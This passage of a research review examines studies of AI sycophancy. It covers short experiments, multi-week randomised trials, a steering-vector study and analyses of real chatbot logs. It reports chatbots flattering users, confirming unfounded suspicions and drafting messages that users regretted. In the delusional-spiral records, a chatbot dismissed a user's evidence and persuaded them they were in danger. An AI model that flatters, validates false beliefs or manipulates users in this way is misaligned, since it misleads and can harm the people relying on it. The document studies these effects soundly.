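In the live chat, the researchers instructed one AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathic. Neither AI judged the case on its merits, and the researchers had looked for conflicts in which either side might have a point. The critical AI therefore did not represent honest advice, and it may have persuaded some people to apologise for things that were not their fault.

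This makes the main result hard to interpret. The reported increase of about one point, or 25%, implies average conviction ratings of roughly 5.2 after the sycophantic chat and 4.2 after the critical one. Participants gave these ratings only after the chat, so the sycophantic AI may have raised their conviction, the critical AI may have lowered it, or both.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition. In their experience, participants often took a neutral reply as implicit approval, which makes a neutral AI difficult to build. When they checked how ordinary models would have continued the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic AI did. This suggests that the sycophantic condition was realistic, but the critical AI does not resemble any ordinary product.

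Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had a better baseline. They ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. One validated their views, one questioned them, one had no special instructions, and the control talked about owning dogs and cats. A second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

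*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. A comparison of only those two chatbots would have shown a gap of about five points, nearly half of it because the disagreeable chatbot made attitudes less extreme. The proportions could be quite different for personal quarrels, but without a control group, researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from validation. The validating chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

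The third experiment separated validation from information. Some chatbots supported or opposed the user with facts, and others did so without any. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did, but only when the chatbots used facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These findings fit the number-puzzle results of Batista and Griffiths and suggest that a chatbot could mislead people through the information it selects, even without complimenting them.

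Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots raised people's ratings of themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants regarded these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In this respect, the participants resembled the naive user in the formal models.

A control group with no chat can show whether an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot is worse than no advice. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann used one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with 1,500 participants. Each person made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

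The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The more sycophantic AI brought them together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

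The ordinary AI made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which is good evidence that slanted advice can still inform. It is weaker evidence about quarrels and worries, because a chatbot has a good deal of information about investing but only the woman's own account of her partner. The chatbot can give her less new information, so the slant may matter more.

### Approval, opinions and the quality of work

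People may enjoy an agreeable chatbot without changing their minds or working any worse. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured all three outcomes using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. A mildly sycophantic version could criticise gently, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy. The fourth, used for comparison, had no added instructions about its manner.

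The four versions had similar general knowledge, but their accuracy differed greatly after a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong answer. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the unmodified model 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. The unmodified model was thus already fairly sycophantic, which makes it a poor stand-in for a neutral AI.

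In the first study, 200 people discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that people rated their more sycophantic AI as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Disagreement lowers approval, but there is no sign here that flattery beyond the usual level raises it, which matters wherever developers use approval ratings in training.

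Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the unmodified model. The difference across all four versions was just short of significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects on opinion.

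In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after AI feedback. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, and the other groups added 7 to 9. The emails improved in every group, and an AI grader found no significant difference in final quality. Given the confidence intervals, a difference from the unmodified model of more than about 0.2 points on a 0-to-5 scale is unlikely. Naveed and Fain note that the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit from better feedback.

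They also point out that their instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed. People may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful version might stay as accurate and lose less approval.

### After the survey ends

These studies measured their outcomes within minutes of the chat. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise, but did not check later whether they did. A man who feels vindicated at the end of a 20-minute survey may apologise the next morning, when he sees his partner is still upset. The researchers also told participants afterwards that the experiment had determined the AI's stance. This was ethically sound, but a later follow-up would have measured the combined effect of the chat and the correction.

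The researchers also chose the topics. Participants in the political studies discussed gun control or plastic bags because they were asked to, not because the issue was troubling them that day. The live-chat participants discussed their own conflicts, but these had to be very similar to one of four low-stakes situations, which ruled out about half of the recruits. Agreement might affect the woman with the text messages more than it affects a paid participant recalling an old disagreement, because she opens her chatbot when she is most worried.

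No participant came back for a second session, so nobody knows whether the one-point difference in conviction would have faded, lasted or grown. It could not have kept growing by a point with each conversation, because someone who started at 4.2 would have reached the top of the seven-point scale in the third. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did use repeated sessions.

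## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

The most direct evidence on repeated agreement comes from a three-week trial that Ibrahim and colleagues ran in early 2026. They recruited 1,400 American adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People with an AI had 12 conversations, four a week, of at least seven turns each. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

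For each conversation, participants picked a personal topic from a list of 16 that the researchers had designed so that agreement could do harm. People described something questionable they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. These topics gave the trial a better chance of detecting an effect, but they also make the results a poor guide to everyday chatbot use, most of which involves no such decision.

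### What changed and what did not

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. The preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The table shows the differences between the two groups on these and other outcomes.

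| Outcome | Difference (Cohen's d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.19 lower | yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | no |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | no |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | no |
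| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | 0.11 higher | no |

Both significant effects are small. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main test, so the satisfaction result needs repeating more than the one on advice-seeking.

Outside the chat, people in the sycophantic group socialised as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The shift in advice-seeking was no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. This is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy affects only a susceptible few, but detecting differences between subgroups takes many more participants than detecting an overall effect.

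### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues think that sycophantic AI competes with friends and family by offering what people usually want from them. In a preliminary study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support, either from someone close or from an AI. They valued understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) far more from someone close than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both.

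The researchers then had 391 people discuss a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic AI higher on understanding and care (d = 0.54) and on recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), the two things they mostly look for in other people. They did not rate it significantly higher on information.

A further study of 592 people looked at how such a chat affects the next conversation with a person. Participants named someone they would normally confide in, talked to one of the two AIs, and then imagined raising the same problem with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The woman with the curt text messages might therefore feel less need to ring her sister. The study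 measured only expectations, not whether people went on to have fewer or worse conversations.

In the three-week trial, people in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the groups, which fits the idea that people are less satisfied with their friends when they compare them with the chatbot. But the trial didn't randomise how understood people felt, so something else, such as a quarrel with a friend that week, could have caused both a narrow gap and low satisfaction.

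The way the researchers built the neutral AI also complicates the explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply without being told to take a side, and a second step then removed any validating or affirming language. If that step also removed phrases like "that sounds hard", the two AIs differed in how much they acknowledged feelings as well as in how much they endorsed conclusions. Part of the advantage in feeling understood would then come from having feelings acknowledged, which a chatbot could do without being sycophantic.

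### Blame and certainty

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a simpler possible explanation for the drop in satisfaction, that an AI that takes someone's side in a quarrel leaves them thinking worse of the other person. In an additional study, 1,099 people had a single conversation with an AI about a conflict. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less.

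This null result seems to conflict with the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, in which people were more convinced that they were right after a sycophantic chat. But those experiments compared the sycophantic AI with a critical one, and the critical AI may have produced much of the difference. The studies also measured different outcomes. A man can feel justified in skipping his brother's party without blaming his brother for anything. The null result also does not cover willingness to apologise.

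Certainty followed a similar pattern in the three-week trial. After their conversations, people in the sycophantic group were more certain of their views than those in the challenging group, but not significantly more certain than those in the neutral group. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, however, a validating chatbot raised certainty compared with a chat about pets.

Under the formal models of delusional spiralling, certainty should grow from session to session, but in the trial it stayed flat or fell slightly. This is only a weak test of those models, because participants chose a topic at each session and the design did not keep them on one question long enough for confirmations to accumulate. A better test would assign people to discuss the same suspicion or theory in all 12 sessions.

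### Acting on the advice

People in the sycophantic group reported stronger intentions to follow the AI's advice. An analysis found that this advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user than the other AIs' advice. If participants followed it, the people around them could be worse off, even though participants did not blame those people any more than before.

People seem to follow a chatbot's advice after the conversation ends. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The rate stayed above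 60% even for advice with serious consequences. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have followed advice to do things they would have done anyway.

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how sycophantic the AI had been overall and whether people followed its advice. When they split sycophancy into parts, people were more likely to have followed advice from an AI that flattered them or sought their validation. The researchers had not planned that analysis and did not vary flattery experimentally. Someone already eager to change might both get more praise from the chatbot and be more likely to follow its advice.

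### Early effects and growing ones

The shift in advice-seeking in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial appeared early and stayed about the same size over the three weeks. However, people had already had four conversations by the end of the first week, so weekly ratings could miss an effect that grew over the first few days and then levelled off.

People did feel increasingly understood by the AI as the sessions went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The AI kept no record of earlier conversations, so it could not have been getting to know them. They may have become better at explaining themselves, or more used to the AI.

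Repetition alone can have this kind of effect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version of the AI knew nothing about them, another received summaries of their previous conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per session, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. Ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness also rose. So in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, only the additional change in the sycophantic group is evidence that agreement had an effect.

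Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a change in the opposite direction. Participants' sense of being understood by the AI fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale over four weeks, and it fell faster with friendlier versions. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these could explain why the results differ. The clearest sign that the effects of agreement compound over time therefore comes from a single measure in a single trial, and that measure is of how people saw the chatbot, not of their wellbeing.

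Memory may still affect how much people reveal. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants shared more personal information with each session, and the number of disclosures rose faster when the AI had summaries of earlier conversations. This result was exploratory, and participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed showed no such difference.

### Liking and wanting

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without labels and in random order, and then pick the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

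Each of those conversations lasted only three turns, so the choice reflects a first impression. Kirk and colleagues examined what happens to first impressions over a month. They drew on motivation research, which distinguishes liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two normally go together, but some people, for example, keep checking their phones long after they have stopped enjoying it.

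Their trial varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. Relationship-seeking is distinct from agreement, since a friendly AI can still tell users they are wrong, but the two overlapped in practice. On standard tests, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting the researchers examined to 88.6% at the warmest, though these settings covered a somewhat wider range than the trial's. However, half the participants debated government policy with an AI that argued for a fixed position regardless of their views. The results are therefore mainly evidence about warmth, and only indirect evidence about agreement.

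To control the AI's manner, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues trained one additional list of numbers, v, using nearly 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. During a conversation, they changed the activations h at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 to

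h + λv,

where λ sets the strength and direction of the change. A positive λ made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and a negative λ made them less likely. The trial used five values, from −1 to 1.

Written instructions would have been easier than steering, but users can persuade a model to ignore them. In simulated conversations, a request such as "act more like a tool" shifted the behaviour of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, and that of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. Steering also let the researchers plot a curve from low to high doses, as they would for a drug.

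In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel study, 1,506 others had one session and answered questions again about a month later. In both studies, the researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

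At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the distant versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the distant AI. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. If the same pattern holds for agreement, a developer who collects ratings only after first conversations would overestimate how much people will value an agreeable model a month later.

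Wanting did not fall in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and somewhat faster with the friendlier AIs. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. This rise could reflect growing attachment, but it could also be an ordinary reaction to something ending.

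By the end of the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session study, the relationship-seeking AI had no significant effect on this. The difference between the studies does not establish that repetition created the demand. The daily users answered on their last day with the AI, whereas the single-session group answered after a month without it, so an initial effect of one session could have faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

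Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual participants and found that 23% showed rising sadness at parting together with falling enjoyment, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. Some people would fit it by chance because ratings fluctuate from week to week, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking AI, with about one extra case for every 23 people exposed, and about one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics.

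Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and were lower at the maximum. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, below the peak. Memory did not significantly affect how much people enjoyed the AI or their psychological health, but people whose AI had memory saw it as slightly more like a friend.

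Using relationship-seeking AI for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People felt better right after talking to the friendlier versions, but this effect shrank over the sessions. The trial found some increase in attachment, but no matching benefit or measurable harm from the AI's friendliness.

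Other evidence suggests that this attachment is usually weak. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that bonds with robots and chatbots have not been shown to be true attachment or a distinct addiction. But someone who checks compulsively, like the woman with the curt text messages, could still return to a chatbot every evening without feeling any affection for it.

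### Effects of use and of topic

If chatbot use changes people's social lives whatever the chatbot says, an effect of use could be mistaken for an effect of agreement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and interacted with more people. The difference in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Two weeks after the restriction ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

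Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would usually ask the AI for, such as a recipe. This suggests that a chatbot could reduce contact with other people even without flattery, since an accurate, impartial one could also replace a phone call to a relative. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, by contrast, sycophancy made no significant difference to time spent with others. Together, the results suggest that using a chatbot affects how much company people have, while its agreement affects how satisfying they find that company. This interpretation is tentative because the two trials differ in many other ways.

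The deactivation results also warrant caution. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, which may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers obtained similar estimates after adjusting for this difference, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also links heavy use to loneliness. In this four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use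 rather than the reverse. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show ChatGPT's average effect on people.

The researchers assigned each person a format and a topic. Some people typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more emotionally expressive one. At equal amounts of use, people who used the expressive voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, which would be surprising if an engaging manner were harmful in itself. But people used the expressive voice for about six minutes a day and text for about four. Because the format affected how long people used the AI, comparing them at equal amounts of use may distort the result.

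In several trials, people who discussed personal topics with a chatbot fared slightly worse on some measures of wellbeing. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned a personal topic each day ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but were also less dependent on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health after a month of personal conversations than after a month of policy debates, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Luettgau and colleagues found that people felt slightly worse after discussing a personal problem than after discussing a hobby, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. None of these comparisons varied how much the AI agreed. They suggest that discussing one's problems with a chatbot may itself be slightly harmful, so trials of sycophancy need a neutral AI that discusses the same problems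 to separate this effect from the effect of sycophancy.

Supportive chatbots do not necessarily make people lonelier. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam listened, validated students' feelings and checked in on them. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, though students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing. The students with a human partner were also the most likely to continue their assigned activity after the study ended.

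Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students more often returned empathy to a person. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. If so, making a chatbot more understanding would not close the gap. The trial shows that two weeks of steady validation can leave loneliness about the same, but it does not isolate the effect of agreement, because a human partner differs from a chatbot in many respects.

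### Returning by choice, and for longer

None of these trials let agreement influence how often people came back. Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled 12 sessions, paid participants at a median rate of $12 an hour and added a $10 bonus for completing all of them. About 84% of the people with an AI completed every session, with no significant difference between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging groups. In everyday life, an agreeable chatbot might do most of its harm by leading people to use it nightly instead of weekly, which a fixed schedule prevents. A trial could test this by letting people use the chatbot whenever they like and recording when they open it and what they ask.

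Researchers also made their chatbots safer than some products may be. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the AI escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. These precautions are right in research, but they exclude some of the most concerning cases from the trials.

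The trials are also limited by the models they used. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal activations they could edit, so they used one smaller than the leading models of its time. A newer model might flatter less or flatter more skilfully. The difference between the sycophantic and neutral conditions still estimates the effect of a given change in a model's behaviour, but it does not measure how much sycophancy people encounter in current products.

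Averages can also hide serious effects in a few people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to analyse more than three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. A trial of 1,364 people from the general population would include few such users, and a large effect on them would barely move the average. Luettgau and colleagues did check for individual deterioration after participants' single conversation. Roughly 6% to 8% of participants became markedly more depressed or anxious over the next two to three weeks, but the share was about the same in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies.

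Three or four weeks is also short compared with the months over which people develop habits. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would intensify or level off with longer use. The nearest evidence for longer periods is observational. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research by Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year and linked increases in chatbot use to loneliness. They measured how much people used chatbots, not how often the chatbots agreed with them.

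## Analyses of real conversation records

Records of real conversations can capture severe cases that are too rare to appear in most trials and would be unethical to cause deliberately. They can also cover months of use that researchers did not have to arrange or pay for. But researchers working from records do not control who talks to the chatbot or what it says, which makes it harder to separate the effects of agreement from people's reasons for seeking it.

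### One week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In reality distortion, the chatbot confirms a false or unfounded belief, for example by telling someone with vague symptoms that they have the rare disease they fear. In value judgement distortion, the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is "toxic". In action distortion, the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, such as a break-up text.

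Only reality distortion comes close to measuring sycophancy. The other two mostly measure how much people delegate, and the grading instructions for value judgements exclude cases where the chatbot only validates a judgement the user already holds. If a man says he was right to skip his brother's party and Claude agrees, that does not count unless Claude also judges the brother. Cheng and colleagues' experiments were about this kind of endorsement, so the study leaves out much of what they tested.

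To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation mild or severe when a person rated it moderate, and still pass. The screening also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The resulting rates are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

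Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild signs of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

These averages are a poor guide to people who discuss their private lives with a chatbot, because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, and under 1% of those showed moderate or severe signs. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in a chart from Anthropic) and roughly 5% for both health and society and culture.

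Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation and rarely from outright fabrication. It most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, which is what the woman with the curt text messages asks about every evening.

In most of the reality distortion cases, the problem grew as the conversation went on. A user would voice a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build on the confirmation. Conversations involving value judgements or actions mostly stayed at the same level. This is some evidence of compounding within a conversation, but an AI model inferred the pattern from summaries of groups of conversations, without measuring each message in order. The researchers also looked only at conversations rated moderate or severe, so they may have missed users who started with an implausible theory and then calmed down.

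### Regret and approval

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270).

In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately. The summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which the software wrote as illustrations, not exact quotations. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs.

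The true rates of regret are probably higher, because the analysis detects regret only if a user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison rate for those. It therefore shows that some of Claude's drafts turned out badly, but it can't show whether they turned out worse than what the users would have written themselves.

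Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The approval rate was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. It was well below 79.8% where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above it where they had adopted a false belief. A developer who relied on these ratings would learn about messages that users regretted, but not about false beliefs that users still held.

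Timing may explain part of the higher approval. Overall approval rose from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% in the second half of 2025, and interactions with distortion potential became more common over the same period. A disproportionate share of them therefore came from months when overall approval was higher. This alone could put their approval rate up to four points above the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held across topics, but they use a single overall rate for comparison, which does not control for month. The ratings also do not show whether users would have liked a more balanced reply just as much, since they never saw one.

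### What a preference model rewarded

If users approve of disempowering replies, a preference model, the scoring model used in RLHF, might learn to favour them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message, such as a request to confirm a suspicion, that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that seemed most likely to elicit one and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each.

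The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. Raising N increases the preference model's influence on the selection, so the share of disempowering replies should rise if the model scores them highly and fall if it scores them poorly. With a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share barely changed. Training an assistant to score well on this preference model would therefore probably neither create the problem nor remove it.

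The published examples show that the test was mostly about how directive a reply was. In one, an overwhelmed user who had not eaten asked the AI to "just decide for me". A reply that gave firm orders scored 0.838, while one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. If the scores follow the standard formula for preference models, they imply that people would prefer the firm reply about 73% of the time.

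In another example, a user had drafted a polite message asking a roommate to pay the bills on time, then lost their nerve and considered dropping the matter. One reply argued against waiting and told the user to send the message. The grader classed it as disempowering, but it scored 1.026, compared with 0.626 for a reply that made a similar case and then asked what the user was afraid of. The first reply could be useful disagreement for someone who habitually avoids conflict, so the test does not settle whether preference models reward agreement. The grader was also unreliable, and sometimes classed replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

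### Why single transcripts cannot show a person changing

Among the rated interactions, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was gradual.

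Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have fallen as models improved, so that other conversations made up a larger share of the total. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If so, more agreeable models are a less likely explanation than changes in who used or rated Claude.

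Even if the increase were real, it would not show that any individual got worse, because more people in difficulty may have started using the service. To find out, researchers would have to link each person's conversations over time, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons.

This separation can hide a habit completely. One example of a moderate case in the grading instructions is a user who asks eight times in one conversation whether they wronged their sister. If the user asked once an evening for eight evenings instead, the conversations could receive eight mild ratings with nothing to connect them. The woman with the curt text messages might also not stand out on any single night.

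Researchers also cannot convert a rate per conversation into a rate per person. If every conversation carried the same 0.076% risk of severe reality distortion potential, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one in a year. If a small group of users accounted for nearly all of them, most people would never have one and a few would have dozens. The data fit both possibilities. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound because people who act on false beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs, but they did not test this.

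### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses long records from the same people rather than single transcripts. The 19 participants, or in some cases their relatives, supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Eleven of the records include dates, and these span from just under a year to almost three years.

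All 19 cases involved reports of psychological harm. The researchers found participants through a survey about harmful chatbot use, a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. They excluded records that showed no sign of delusions. The study can therefore describe what happened in severe cases, but not how common they are or what sets these users apart from others.

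Several of these histories began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and was eventually planning a wedding with a character the chatbot played. Another became attached to a character while writing a screenplay. A third doubted that the chatbot was sentient and showed it articles and other people's accounts as evidence that it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered a suppressed truth. One participant, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

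The records capture changes that a three-week trial could not have, but they do not show what would have happened without the chatbot, and some participants had already received psychiatric diagnoses. The records also contain little about life outside the chat, so a job loss or a period without sleep might not appear in them. Researchers could learn more by pairing such records with regular questionnaires and with records from heavy users who came to no harm.

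### How an AI model labelled the messages

After reading the records, Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the threshold was 9 for those about self-harm and violence and for a few others.

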